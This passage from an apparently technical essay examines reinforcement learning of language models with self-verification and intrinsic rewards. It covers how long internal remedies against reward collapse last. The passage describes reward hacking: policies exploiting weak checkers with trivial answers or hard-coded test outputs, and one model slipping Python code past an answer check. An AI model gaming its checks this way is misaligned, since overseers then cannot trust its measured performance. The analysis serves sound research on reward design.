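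The result also depended on the model and the prompt. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B learned with only one of two verification prompts, which instructed it to reject empty or non-arithmetic answers and not to search for its own solution. The instruction-tuned version learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. Its instruction tuning may have included human examples or preferences.

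He et al. classify self-verification as an external reward, but the model itself gives the verdict, as it does when it grades its own essays. Self-verification worked here because these arithmetic puzzles are much easier to check than to solve. A short program could check them perfectly without a reference solution, because each puzzle states the numbers and the target. The comparison run used such a program, and its reward was the experiment's real example of an external reward that needs no labels.

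### Mechanical checks can be hacked too

He and colleagues argue that a compiler or proof checker stays equally reliable as models improve. The check may not change, but a stronger policy can get better at finding what the check misses. In that respect, the check resembles a frozen reward model, though it usually has far fewer errors.

A Countdown checker that only evaluated the expression would accept "23" as a solution for a target of 23, so it must also confirm that the answer uses each given number exactly once. Software tests have the same weakness. If the tests for a sorting program always use the same three lists, a policy can pass by writing a program that stores the three sorted lists.

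Li and colleagues reported a milder case in 2025, in which their policy began to include Python code in its answers to mathematics problems. They regarded this as hacking the answer check, because the code was an unverified shortcut to the final number. They therefore gave zero reward to any answer containing executable code. Whether using code this way counts as hacking is debatable, since the final number can still be correct, but the check clearly didn't measure everything they wanted from a solution. The penalty may also have led the model to use a better method, since Shao and colleagues had found that the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, was much less accurate when it used Python.

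### How long the internal remedies lasted

Only some of these remedies add information about which answers are right:

| Remedy | Outside information | Length of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most stable settings | None | About 1,000 updates, 4 passes | Collapsed |
| Majority vote on 32 problems | None | 600 updates, 600 passes | Stable, with little left to learn |
| Selective Internal Feedback | None | 115 updates, 1 pass | Slight decline |
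| CARE | True answers for 20% of each batch | 2 passes | Stable |

Early stopping also uses outside information when labelled problems determine the stopping point.

The test of Selective Internal Feedback lasted only 115 updates, which is too short to settle the dispute. He et al. trained with majority voting for one pass through each of four datasets. Accuracy was still steady or rising at the end of the runs on about 8,000 and 17,000 problems, but the policy clearly hacked the reward in the runs on 40,000 and 56,000. At their usual 64 problems per update, the two shorter runs had roughly 125 and 270 updates, and the two longer ones 625 and 875. Ordinary majority voting could therefore also show steady or rising accuracy after 115 updates.

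Self-certainty is the best counterexample to the claim that every intrinsic reward collapses. In He and colleagues' appendix, it stayed stable with different numbers of rollouts, and it was the only reward that didn't collapse with a KL penalty. But those runs also lasted about one pass, and accuracy hardly improved in the runs with different numbers of rollouts.

No purely internal remedy in these experiments kept improving a model through a long run on a large dataset. Runs on small datasets can avoid collapse, so "fundamental limit" is too strong if it means that every run must collapse. It is more accurate as a claim about continued learning, because the runs that stayed stable longest without outside information had little left to learn. To challenge that claim, Selective Internal Feedback would need to keep improving a model for four passes through DAPO-17k. That is about 1,060 updates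 at its current batch size, roughly nine times as long as its MATH run.
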